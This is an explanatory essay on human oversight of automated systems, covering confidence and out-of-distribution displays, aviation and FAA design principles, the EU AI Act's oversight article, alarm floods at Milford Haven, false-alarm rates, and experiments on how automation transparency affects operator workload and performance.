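The planned action is arguably the most useful thing to show, because an operator can check it without knowing how the model produced it. In the invented driving example, the car needed to brake at 0.37 g. If a learned controller plans to brake at 0.20 g, two bars side by side show a shortfall of 0.17 g. But if the sensors have missed the car ahead, both bars may show zero. Outlining each detected vehicle lets the driver check the detections independently by comparing the outlines with the road. Some learned controllers produce only the next command, so their developers would need to add a separate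 prediction to have a plan to show.

Confidence is the easiest of the four to misread. Many models that classify objects give each category a score, then convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. To do this, the model raises the number *e*, about 2.72, to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Suppose a model knows only cars, trucks and bicycles, and its camera sees a horse-drawn cart. If the scores are 4, 1 and 0, the percentage for "car" is

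e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 / 58.3 = 94%.

The model has no category for a cart, so it divides 100% among the three categories it has. A bar at 94% shows only that "car" scored much higher than the other two, and the object may still be something else.

A physical constraint holds whatever the software calculates. If the change in a tank's water volume doesn't match the measured flow in and out, there must be a leak, a faulty meter or something missing from the drawing. A confidence bar can show 94% without anything outside the model having to be true. One wrong answer doesn't contradict that figure either, because a model that is right 94% of the time is still wrong in six cases out of a hundred.

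Developers can check displayed confidence against past results, but a good overall match can hide poor accuracy in some conditions. Suppose a model showed 90% confidence in each of 1,000 cases and was right in 900 of them. It was right in 874 of the 950 cases in clear weather (92%). In the 50 cases in fog, it was right only 26 times (52%), though the driver saw the same 90% bar as in clear weather.

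Even so, a confidence display can help. It helped the pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, where the aid was also a learned model.

Distance from familiar data can warn of some conditions in which the confidence is unreliable. Suppose the drivers in a model's training examples left larger gaps at higher speeds, with a correlation of 0.9 between speed and gap. Now a car is one standard deviation faster than average, and its gap is one standard deviation smaller. Neither value is unusual alone, but the combination is. A standard measure of distance for two correlated variables is

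distance² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²),

where *a* and *b* are the two deviations from average and *r* is the correlation. With *a* = 1, *b* = −1 and *r* = 0.9, the distance is about 4.5. For a car with the same speed and a gap one standard deviation larger than average, it is only about 1.0. A designer could draw the training examples as a cloud and the current situation as a point, so that the driver sees the point leave the cloud.

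With camera images, developers have to choose what to measure in place of speed and gap, and they often use values from inside a learned model. The distance then depends on what that model picks up, so a strange scene may appear familiar. A driver who sees high confidence and a large distance together still has good reason to be careful, because nobody has tested the confidence estimate in those conditions. Designers should therefore avoid drawing confidence or distance with the same solid line as a braking limit. A blurred edge or a separate area of the display would help operators remember that both are estimates.

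## Why not tell operators about every automated subsystem?

The officers of the Royal Majesty did not know that their GPS receiver had lost its satellite signal, and the captain of Flight 006 did not know that his autopilot could not correct any further. A simple rule requiring designers to tell operators what every automated subsystem is doing would have covered both cases.

### The case for the rule

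*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) examined why the industry was worried about automation even though accident rates in US air transport had been level or falling for about two decades. Some accidents seemed to come from the way crews and automation worked together. In some cases the automation did what its designers intended, but in a mode that was unsafe at the time, as on an Indian Airlines A320 landing at Bangalore. It could also reach its limits without anyone noticing, as on Flight 006.

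Billings responded with a chain of principles that he thought followed from aviation law, which makes the pilot in command responsible for the flight and gives that pilot almost unlimited authority.

- To command, the pilot must be involved, either by flying the aircraft or by managing the people and machines that fly it.
- To be involved, the pilot must be informed. Without a continuing flow of information about the flight, "involvement becomes random."
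- The pilot must be able to monitor the automation, because it is fallible. Flight-critical computers in particular tend to fail in unpredicted ways.
- The automation must be predictable, since a pilot recognizes a failure by comparing what the automation does with what it normally does.
- The automation must also monitor the pilot, who is fallible too.
- Pilots and automation must each know what the other intends, because nobody can monitor an action well without knowing its purpose.

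The argument for covering every subsystem comes from Billings's reason for having a pilot at all. In 1991, automation could already do nearly all the continuous work of controlling an aircraft, but Billings wanted a person in charge because weather, aircraft and the automation itself sometimes behave in ways nobody has foreseen. People can pick a signal out of noise, reason when they are uncertain, and draw on similar experiences, but they can't apply these abilities to a subsystem whose state they can't see. A designer who hides a subsystem because it seems unimportant is predicting which failures will happen, and Billings wanted a pilot because such predictions are unreliable.

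Flight 006 supports the argument. The control wheel was within about 3 degrees of the autopilot's limit for more than a minute and a half before the captain disconnected the autopilot, so a pilot who checked the wheel once a minute would have seen it there.

But Billings also worried about giving pilots too much information. New displays could show pilots much more, which also gave them considerably more to process. Billings thought this could isolate pilots from the aircraft, since an overloaded person concentrates on a few things and misses others that matter. Billings wrote partly to start a discussion of how much information is too much, and did not propose a figure. Billings preferred to simplify the automation, because simpler automation needs a simpler display.

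### How the rule entered standards and law

*Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, turned these ideas into requirements for the agency's own systems. It recommends that an automated system give users enough information to know its mode, intent, function and output, and that it inform them when it fails or its performance degrades. When the autopilot is in VNAV ALT mode, its intent is to stay at the present altitude past the planned descent point, its function is to control the vertical path, and its output is the commands to the control surfaces. A pilot who knew only the mode and the output could still miss the descent.

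A stronger recommendation, which cites later work by Billings, is that designers should make sure users always know what each automated system is doing, whether it is malfunctioning, and what the results are. This is close to the literal rule that operators should be told about every subsystem.

The same chapter also limits how much attention automation may demand. Automation should not require more thinking or interrupt people at critical moments, and using it must not take significant attention away from the main task. The FAA counts monitoring the automation as such a distraction. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so the limit on distraction is a requirement, while keeping users continuously aware of each system is only a recommendation. The standard also requires that automation failures "be made unambiguously obvious." A designer can meet both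 requirements by making failures prominent and normal operation quiet, but users then lose some of their continuous awareness of each system.

The European Union's AI Act contains a more general version in Article 14, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance. They must also be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also mentions the tendency to over-rely on a system's output.

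Article 14 does not apply yet because amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The requirements will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Article 14 requires "appropriate and proportionate" oversight measures but does not require an indication for each component. A provider could comply with a few well-chosen displays or try to comply by showing everything.

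### How quickly the information grows

Suppose a control room has 20 automated subsystems, and each can be off, on standby, active or failed. An operator checks every subsystem's indicator once a minute, spending half a second on each. These figures are invented, as are the smaller and larger control rooms in the table.

| Subsystems | Possible indications | Pairs that might interact | Joint states | Viewing time needed |
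| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 1,024 | 4% |
| 20 | 80 | 190 | about 1.1 trillion | 17% |
| 100 | 400 | 4,950 | about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 83% |

For *n* subsystems, there are 4*n* possible indications, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of subsystems and 4ⁿ joint states, and the operator looks at indicators for *n*/2 seconds of every minute. Adding a twenty-first subsystem to the room with 20 adds only four indications, but it adds 20 pairs and quadruples the number of joint states.

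Most of the 1.1 trillion joint states would never occur, and many of the rest would be harmless because the subsystems involved don't affect each other. Operators don't have to memorize them. They are mainly a problem for designers, who cannot test every state or write a message for each one, so some combinations will surprise both designers and operators.

A more practical concern is that telling operators about every subsystem can give them 80 things to look at and still omit the relationship between two subsystems that they need to know about. On the Royal Majesty, the GPS receiver and the autopilot each indicated its own mode correctly, but the officers had to work out for themselves that the autopilot was steering by an estimated position.

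Even if no subsystems interact, the time it takes to view indicators limits the rule. An operator with 20 indicators has 83% of the time left for other work, which is manageable, but an operator with 100 has only 17% left, or about ten seconds a minute. A hundred is a realistic number, because an airliner in 1991 could contain well over 100 computers and microprocessors, according to Billings, although pilots did not need to follow each one.

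Half a second is also optimistic. In Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens's experiment, participants almost never noticed a wrong mode when their glances were only slightly shorter than that. If understanding an indicator takes one second, checking 20 of them once a minute takes a third of the operator's time, and checking 100 that often is impossible because each round would take 100 seconds.

A sensible operator would check something that can fail in ten seconds almost constantly, but could leave something that changes slowly for five minutes. To do this, the operator has to know which indicators need frequent checks, and a rule that covers every subsystem doesn't rank them. The percentages also only estimate how long the operator's eyes are occupied. Measuring the workload a display adds takes experiments.

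### Clutter and competition for attention

A new indicator also makes the existing ones harder to find. In a hypothetical example, an operator who checks 20 lights a second in random order would take about half a second on average to find one abnormal light among 20, and about two seconds among 80. A distinctive color or greater brightness can make the light stand out, but only while few other lights share it.

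Indicators compete for the operator's attention even when the operator can find them all. The FAA standard defines critical functions as those whose failure can bring down the system if nobody responds immediately. Someone who monitors such a function separately can respond to a malfunction within about a second, but someone busy with another task takes several seconds, which may be too long. The standard concludes that critical functions need constant attention, but one person can give constant attention to only one thing. If a control room has three critical functions and one operator, the designer has to combine them in a single display, automate the first response, or hire more people, because adding two more indicators would not solve the problem.

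The standard also describes how experts in complex systems have coped with poorly designed automation by using only some of its functions, especially when they were busy. An operator could respond similarly to an overcrowded display by watching a few familiar indicators and ignoring the rest. The operator would then be choosing under pressure which subsystems to follow, even though the designer had followed the rule by providing information about all of them.

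### Alarm floods and the Milford Haven explosion

Giving each subsystem an alarm would reduce the time operators spend checking displays, because a noise or flash can get their attention when they aren't looking. This works when problems arrive one at a time, but a single fault often disturbs many measurements. If a pump stops, for example, the flow and pressure after it drop, the level rises in the tank before it and falls in the tank after it, and equipment that depends on the flow overheats. This one fault sets off five alarms, all of them correct, and the one that identifies the cause may not be first on the list.

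The process industries call the result an alarm flood. Guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines it as alarms arriving faster than the operator can effectively manage them. In its example, a flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

On July 24, 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, in Wales. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, an introduction by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says that staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the incident. HSE's investigators reported that the two operators had 275 alarms to deal with in the last 11 minutes. That is an average of one every 2.4 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read an alarm and far too little to decide what to do about it.

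HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms as one of several causes. The control system indicated that a valve was open when it was shut, and the refinery had modified the plant without assessing the consequences. The staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The control room's graphics gave no adequate overview of the process, so the operators could not see clearly how hundreds of separate reports fitted together.

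The shut valve kept liquid from leaving a vessel while more flowed in. A comparison of inflow and outflow, like the one on the DURESS display, could have shown that the vessel was filling, if it used measured flow rather than flow inferred from the valve's indicated position. As at Three Mile Island, another indication based on the same false signal would have made matters worse.

Alarm rates are now a standard measure of whether a plant has this problem. IChemE (2021) compared the figures in IEC 62682, an international standard, with those in a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA).

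| Measure | IEC 62682 | EEMUA guide | Milford Haven, last 11 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average rate in normal operation | 1 alarm in 10 minutes is acceptable | fewer than 1 in 10 minutes | not applicable |
| Peak rate when the plant is upset | fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes | fewer than 10 | 250 per 10 minutes |

Milford Haven's final alarm rate was at least 25 times the peak in either document, although IEC 62682's peak figure covers the start of an upset and the refinery had been in trouble for hours. The comparison predates the guide's current edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reported that this fourth edition aligns the guide's terminology with the latest standards and adds material on remote sites. HSE lists the third edition as a related document for *Operator Response within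 Instrumented Safety Functions*, its guidance on safety functions that depend on an operator's response.

Both measures are needed because an average can hide a flood of alarms. A plant with one alarm every ten minutes has 144 a day, but so does a plant with 144 in one hour and none for the rest of the day. Neither measure shows whether the alarms are useful, so a plant could meet both targets even if it had removed alarms that operators need and kept useless ones.

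Milford Haven is stronger evidence against announcing everything than against displaying everything. A status light makes no noise, and nobody has to acknowledge it. Most process alarms also concern the plant rather than the automation. In practice, though, the distinction between announcing and displaying is less clear because, as IChemE noted, plants use alarms for many kinds of indicators and notifications, not only for abnormal conditions. A rule that operators must know about every subsystem gives designers one more reason to add such alarms.

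### When most alarms are false

Every alarm in a flood can be true, but when a hazard is rare, most alarms about it may be false even if the detector is very good.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe cases, and one case in 1,000 has a hazard. The expected numbers in 100,000 cases are:

| | Hazard present | No hazard | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
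| No alarm | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The share of alarms that are true is

99 / (99 + 999) = 9%.

The operator responds to about 11 alarms for each real hazard. The detector detects 99% of hazards, but an operator who hears an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real, and that depends on how rare the hazard is. If the hazard were present in one case out of ten, 92% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

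A designer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but then the detector misses more hazards. Suppose the higher threshold catches 90% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of safe cases. There are now about 100 false alarms and 90 true ones, so 47% of the alarms are true, but the detector misses ten hazards instead of one. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how bad a missed hazard is and how people respond to false alarms.

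The problem grows if every subsystem has its own detector. Assume that each makes one independent check a minute, with the original false-alarm rate of 1%, and nothing is wrong anywhere. With 20 subsystems, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given minute is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%,

and with 100 subsystems it is 63%. On average, the 20 detectors produce two false alarms every ten minutes, twice the rate that IEC 62682 considers acceptable in normal operation. The 100 detectors produce ten, which puts the operator on the edge of an alarm flood while the plant is working perfectly. A real detector might repeat the same false alarm for several minutes or stay quiet for days, so the independence is unrealistic, but each added detector still brings its own false alarms.

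An operator who finds nothing wrong after ten alarms in a row will probably finish another task before checking the eleventh. If that one is false too, the delay does no harm, and the operator becomes more likely to delay again. A loud or frequent alarm also interrupts the operator's work, which gives the operator a reason to silence it or switch it off. According to the FAA standard, users tend to ignore, mistrust or turn off alarms that are unlikely to be true (the "cry-wolf" effect). Switching off the detector in the example eliminates the 999 false alarms, but also the 99 true ones.

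The operator is right that most alarms are false (91% of them). Ignoring them may still be a mistake, because an alarm raises the chance of a hazard about ninetyfold, from 0.1% to 9%. If responding takes one minute and missing a hazard would mean losing a day of production, the operator should respond every time. But operators have to spend that minute on every alarm, while most seldom or never experience the loss that a response prevents.

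The FAA recommends telling users that false alarms are inevitable when the hazard is rare. This is honest and may keep people from concluding that the detector is broken. But it doesn't reduce the number of alarms or make it easier to tell true alarms from false ones.

Even a reliable alarm can lead operators to stop checking for themselves. Designers added takeoff configuration warnings to aircraft as a backup in case the crew missed a step on the checklist. Billings observed that, after long periods of dependable service, such devices had become the main protection. In two accidents, at Detroit and Dallas, the crews apparently did not check the configuration themselves, and the warnings did not work. An alarm for every subsystem could therefore lead operators to ignore the alarms that are often false and to stop checking the subsystems whose alarms are nearly always right.

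### Does "informed" mean informed about everything?

A defender of the principle can reply that it calls only for useful information, and the texts largely support this. Billings wanted pilots to have information that fits their responsibilities and includes whatever they need to stay involved. The FAA standard calls for "sufficient" information and allows for data that are always visible, available on request, or absent because the user does not need them. HSE is stricter about alarms, each of which should be useful and relevant to the operator and have a defined response. Only the FAA's advice about continuous awareness of each automated system comes close to a literal rule of telling operators about every subsystem, and the same standard limits how much attention automation may demand.

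The reply is right about what the principle means, but designers still have to work out what information operators need. HSE's requirement that an alarm have a defined response is the most concrete test, and it would have helped in some of the accidents. It would have justified an alarm when the Royal Majesty's receiver switched to dead reckoning, because the proper response was to check the position by another method. It would also have justified one on Flight 006, where the proper response was to trim the rudder, as the captain's manual instructed.

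The test is less helpful for a situation that nobody anticipated, because nobody has defined a response to it. Billings wanted a human pilot for those situations. An operator in one may need a mass balance, the source of a controller's data, or some other fact that never justified an alarm. Under HSE's test, a designer can still display such facts without an alarm, but the test doesn't help the designer decide which ones are worth the space.

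The principle also doesn't settle who should decide what operators are told. Designers know the system but can't know on which shift it will fail, and operators, who know the work, may not know that two subsystems depend on each other. Investigators can usually name the missing indication after an accident, but the designer of the invented control room would have had to choose it in advance from 80 indications and 190 pairs of subsystems.

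## Does showing more about the automation raise workload?

Showing more about the automation raises workload if reading the display adds more work than it saves. An indicator takes time to look at, but it can also save effort. For example, a pilot who can see that the autopilot has almost no correction left doesn't have to work it out from the angle of the control wheel.

Experiments on this question vary automation transparency, which is how far an interface shows what an automated system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Vicente and Rasmussen instead used "transparent" for a computer that operators could look through to the plant. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) distinguishes this "seeing-through" sense from the "seeing-into" sense, in which the automation itself is visible. The experiments use the "seeing-into"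 sense, and many of them call the automated system an "agent," meaning a program that pursues goals with some independence.

### Three levels of transparency

Many researchers design their displays with the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Its three levels roughly match the three parts of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and anticipating.

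- Level 1 shows what the agent is doing, including its goals and proposed actions. For a robot that travels with a squad of soldiers, this might include its remaining battery charge.
- Level 2 shows why, for example that the robot is currently putting saving time ahead of saving power.
- Level 3 shows what the agent expects to happen and how uncertain it is, such as how much charge the robot will have left at the end of its route.

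Experimenters usually add the levels one at a time, so that one condition has Level 1, the next has Levels 1 and 2, and the last has all three. Each added level therefore changes both the kind of information shown and the amount. If workload goes up in the last condition, the predictions (Level 3) may be hard to use, or there may just be more on the screen. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing Level 3 without Level 2.

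Designers also disagree about what belongs at each level. Skraaning and colleagues found that interfaces based on the model sometimes put the same kind of content at different levels, even when the designers worked at the laboratory that created the model. "High transparency" may therefore mean quite different things in different experiments.

### How researchers measure workload

The most common measure is a rating scale, usually the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance from 0 to 100. They then go through all 15 possible pairs of these and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose an item is its weight. If an operator's weights are 5 for mental demand, 4 for time pressure, 3 for effort, 2 for performance, 1 for frustration and 0 for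 physical demand, and the ratings in that order are 70, 60, 65, 40, 30 and 10, the score is

(5 × 70 + 4 × 60 + 3 × 65 + 2 × 40 + 1 × 30 + 0 × 10) / 15 ≈ 60.

If a new display raised this operator's mental demand rating from 70 to 79 and left the other ratings unchanged, the overall score would rise by only 3 points. People also usually fill in the scale once, after the session, so one frantic minute in half an hour of routine work may barely affect the score.

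Another method is to give people a secondary task, such as answering questions, and see whether they get worse at it. A decline suggests that the main task leaves them less capacity. But people with ample spare capacity can absorb some extra demand without a decline, and others may keep up the secondary task by neglecting the main one.

Researchers also record eye movements and pupil size. Longer fixations, the pauses when the eye takes in information, can indicate that people are processing more information, and pupils tend to widen with mental effort. These measures don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they are ambiguous, because a long look at a display may mean that it is confusing or that it contains something worth reading.

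### What 17 studies found

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched papers published from 2000 to the start of 2021 for experiments that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. Only 17 of 1,575 papers met their criteria, the oldest from 2014. Nine concerned military work, mostly with uncrewed aircraft or ground troops. Self-driving cars, civil defense and civil aviation had two papers each, and nuclear power and robotics had one each.

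The results depended partly on what the participants had to do.

| Participants' role | Studies | Workload with more transparency | Performance with more transparency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept or reject the agent's proposals | 6 | No change found | More accurate decisions in three studies, mixed results for speed |
| Supervise the agent and step in | 5 | Lower in three studies, higher in one | Mostly better, but worse in one nuclear experiment |
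| Only watch the agent | 6 | Mixed | Hardly measured |

Nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness. Some found an improvement and others found no effect. The result sometimes depended on how they measured it. One study found an improvement when it tested participants' knowledge of the situation, but not when participants rated their own awareness.

Only two studies found that transparency increased workload. In one, people who watched a robot squad member looked at the display for longer stretches when it showed more of the robot's reasoning, but they also understood the situation better. In the other, people who supervised a small robot on a track reported higher workload, mainly because they rated physical demand higher, even though the task had not become more physical. The researchers thought that participants had experienced the additional text as physical effort.

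Van de Merwe and colleagues concluded that transparency can improve awareness and performance without adding to workload when people evaluate proposals or supervise an agent. The evidence for these benefits is reasonable, but the evidence that workload doesn't rise is weaker, because many of the studies were too small to detect an increase. Their samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. In an experiment comparing two groups of 15, with a typical standard deviation of 15 points in NASA-TLX scores within each group, the groups' averages would have to differ by about 11 points to be significantly different. An increase of 5 points would usually be reported as "no effect."

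### Advice about uncrewed vehicles

A much larger experiment found that transparency lowered workload. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people, mostly students, chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. Which vehicle was better depended on how long each would take to arrive, how easily others could discover it, and how much fuel it would use. The importance of these factors changed between missions, and hazards on a vehicle's path, such as thunderstorms, could change its figures.

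A program called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A and offered the other as Plan B. It sometimes overlooked a hazard or miscalculated the hazard's effect. Participants had up to a minute to choose a plan and say whether the Recommender's information was accurate. The Recommender was reliable on 90% of missions for half of the participants and on 65% for the other half.

Each of these halves was divided again by transparency. With medium transparency, participants saw which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each factor and a bar graph of its final figures. With high transparency, the graph also showed the original figures, the hazards the Recommender had taken into account, and how much it had added or subtracted for each.

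| | Medium transparency | High transparency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctly accepted Plan A and judged the information correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Correctly rejected a wrong Plan A, with the 90% reliable Recommender | 67% | 65% |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the workload difference is small. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, is about 0.4 to 8.8 points.

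High transparency also kept people from rejecting good advice when the Recommender was often wrong. With medium transparency, participants did worse on the first measure when the Recommender was less reliable, but its reliability made no significant difference with high transparency.

But high transparency did not help people reject bad advice. With the more reliable Recommender, participants accepted about a third of its wrong plans at either transparency level. Those with high transparency rejected 76% of wrong plans when the Recommender was less reliable and 65% when it was more reliable. Gegoff and colleagues suspected that participants checked the details less closely when the Recommender was usually right. If so, some of the reduction in workload may have come from skipping checks that would have caught an error. The researchers did not record eye movements, so they could not tell whether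 participants ignored the additional information or read it without understanding it.

Later experiments with much the same task have had similar results. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pools the group's comparisons of low and high transparency from up to six experiments. On average, people with high transparency made faster decisions, reported lower workload and accepted more good advice. However, they were no better at rejecting bad advice and had a stronger bias toward agreeing with the Recommender. The pooled result is more reliable than any individual result, but it comes from one research group using one kind of task.

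### Would text have raised workload?

Most earlier studies of vehicle advice found that transparency left workload unchanged. Gegoff and colleagues suggested that their result differed because they used icons and graphs, whereas others had typically used text. This is plausible and fits the robot experiment in which additional text raised the ratings. But both of their conditions had a bar graph, so their experiment can't show what the graphics contributed.

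The additional information may have lowered workload by sparing participants part of the calculation. Suppose a vehicle would normally take 30 minutes to arrive and a thunderstorm on its path adds 14, but the Recommender adds only 10. With medium transparency, the graph shows a final time of 40 minutes. To find the mistake, a participant has to look up the 30 and the 14 on the map, add them, and compare 44 with 40. With high transparency, the graph shows that the Recommender added 10, so the participant only has to compare this with the 14 on the map. A line of text reading "added 10 minutes for thunderstorm" might have saved just as much work.

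An experiment with four groups could test this.

| | Final figures only | Final figures and how the Recommender got them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Graphics | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Groups 1 and 3 would have the same information, as would groups 2 and 4. If graphics are the reason, the additional information should lower workload in group 4 compared with group 3, but not in group 2 compared with group 1. If the saved arithmetic is the reason, the additional information should lower workload by about the same amount in both comparisons.

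If the additional information lowered workload by 4.6 points with graphics and not at all with text, the experiment would need about 1,300 people in separate groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having each person use all four displays would reduce that number considerably. The researchers should also count how many wrong plans people reject, because a format could lower workload by making people comfortable enough to stop checking.

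### Component displays and agent displays in a nuclear control room

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed nuclear operating crews, rather than students choosing vehicles from a menu. The crews worked in a simulator of a whole plant.

The first two experiments concerned automation that controls individual components. For example, an interlock might prevent a pump from starting while a valve is closed. If the interlock is not visible, an operator whose pump won't start has to search for the reason. The more transparent version showed automatic activity next to the component it affected. It also had separate displays for controllers and automatic programs, and some conditions included spoken messages about what the automation was doing.

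According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the crews with the more transparent displays rated their workload lower, responded faster to minor and major upsets, detected more process deviations and were more successful in reaching their goals. Their rated awareness did not improve in the first experiment. In the second, it improved when the spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

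In the third experiment, an agent carried out the procedures for starting up a cold plant while the crew watched and stepped in when something interrupted it. The more transparent version added displays showing which step the agent was on, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. The added displays did not change the crews' ratings of workload and awareness or their success in reaching goals, but crews with the displays detected fewer deviations in the plant and verified less information than crews without them.

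This is a reason not to rely on workload ratings alone. The crews may have worked just as hard with the new displays but spent some of their effort watching the agent instead of the plant, and a rating of total effort would not show that shift. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggested that the crews lacked the capacity to monitor both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays drew their attention. Skraaning and colleagues later cited this research as a demonstration that showing operators the workings of automation can overload them and distract them from their main tasks.

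Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that transparency works for component-level automation but that designers should be cautious about extending it to agents. The caution is justified, but the experiments do not show that the type of automation made the difference. The third experiment, which tested an agent, also put more of its information on separate displays and gave the crews a different job. Testing a version that marks the agent's current step on the plant display, beside the component it is operating, would help show whether the problem was the agent or the location of the information.

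### Ship navigators and air traffic controllers

People who supervise self-steering ships face a similar problem. For van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, 34 navigators evaluated a system that avoids collisions automatically. They saw 16 traffic situations, half of them more complex than the rest, with four versions of the display. The versions differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

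More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. It also helped them understand the system's reasoning as well in complex traffic as in simple traffic. But when the display included the reasoning, they took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned to do. The delay matters even if the work doesn't feel harder. A few extra seconds are probably fine for a navigator supervising one ship, but the same delay on each of ten ships could mean reaching the last one too late.

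Explaining a system before the work starts avoids this delay. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, used a simplified ship collision task with an imperfect decision aid. In one experiment, some participants learned from the instructions which features of the situation the aid considered. These participants followed its advice more often and performed better. In another, showing an estimate of the aid's confidence beside each recommendation had no benefit. The confidence display in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment did help pilots, so the benefit probably depends on the task and on how informative the estimate is.

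Evidence from air traffic control is more limited. In one study in the 2022 review, people acting as controllers accepted or rejected automated advice on keeping aircraft apart. Fewer aircraft came too close together when the automation was more transparent. This suggests that transparency helps performance, but professional controllers, unlike the participants, already have their own ways of resolving conflicts and have to fit any new display around them.

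### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers change several things at once when they increase transparency. A display that shows more of the automation's reasoning may add text, add another window to watch, or spare the operator a calculation. The first two tend to raise workload and the third tends to lower it, so experiments on "transparency" can easily get opposite results. On this view, the nuclear and vehicle experiments are consistent, because workload fell when the information was close to what operators were already checking and saved them a step.

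Participants' lack of experience also matters. Twelve of the 17 studies in the review used students or other people who did not do the work professionally. Novices may find a detailed display harder than experts do, because they are still learning what its parts mean. In the second of Tatasciore and colleagues' 2025 experiments, high transparency improved accuracy and speed among people who used it in the last 50 missions, after practice with the task, but made no difference to either among those who used it in the first 50. A short experiment can therefore miss a benefit that takes time to appear. However, experts could do worse than novices with a new display if it disrupts habits that already work.

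In the same researchers' first experiment, participants rated their workload higher when they could choose between low and high transparency for each mission than when the experimenters chose, although they had only half as many missions to complete. In the second experiment, participants rated their workload after every mission, and the ratings did not differ significantly. Participants chose high transparency for only about 40% of missions, and some never chose it.

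The most serious gap in the evidence concerns emergencies. Ratings from routine work can't show how much a display will add to workload when the operator has no time to spare. The workload ratings for the engine displays, for example, were low and did not differ. Suppose routine work takes 30 seconds of an operator's attention in every minute, an emergency takes 55, and a new display takes 10 to read. The operator has time to read the display during routine work, but in an emergency it would raise the total to 65 seconds a minute. A good version that also saved 15 seconds of working out what the automation is doing would lower the emergency total to 50.

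| | Without the display | With a display that saves nothing | With a display that saves 15 seconds in an emergency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine work | 30 seconds | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Emergency | 55 seconds | 65 seconds | 50 seconds |

In routine work, the two displays are equally demanding, and both leave the operator with time to spare. In an emergency, one display gives the operator more than 60 seconds of work per minute, so something has to go unwatched. The other leaves the operator with more spare time than having no display. An experiment would therefore need to include an emergency to show the difference in workload.

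Hiding automation can keep workload low in routine work but raise it sharply when something goes wrong. *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* describes a sudden rise in workload when something unexpected happens and the operator can't make sense of the automation. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched up too steeply. Skraaning and colleagues described how Boeing treated MCAS as a fail-safe function that would work in the background, and left it out of the flight crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. MCAS added nothing to pilots' workload as long as it did not activate. Before two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor made it push the nose down repeatedly, and the crews had to counteract a system they could not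 see or understand.

The two component-level experiments in the nuclear simulator are the best evidence that transparency can help at such moments, because trained crews handled major upsets and still rated their workload lower. However, the crews knew they were in a simulator and were probably expecting trouble. A harder test would let the automation run normally for several long shifts, then introduce a fault without warning and record what operators stop checking while they handle it.

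## How can operators be kept informed at a low cost in attention?

A new display demands attention when operators look at it and when they work out what it means. Designers can reduce this demand by combining readings, hiding normal ones, presenting information through touch or peripheral vision, keeping detail behind a summary, or changing how much the display shows from moment to moment. Each technique leaves information out or moves it elsewhere, so it can fail when the operator needs that information.

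### Combining readings into one figure

Integration combines several readings into one graphic, often through an emergent feature such as the straight edge along a row of equal bars. The operator takes one look instead of several and does no arithmetic. In an air traffic control experiment, 13 novices used a diagram that showed directly whether two aircraft were on conflicting paths, and 11 did the same task without it. The group with the diagram detected conflicts better and rated the task much easier. The groups were small, and professional controllers might gain less.

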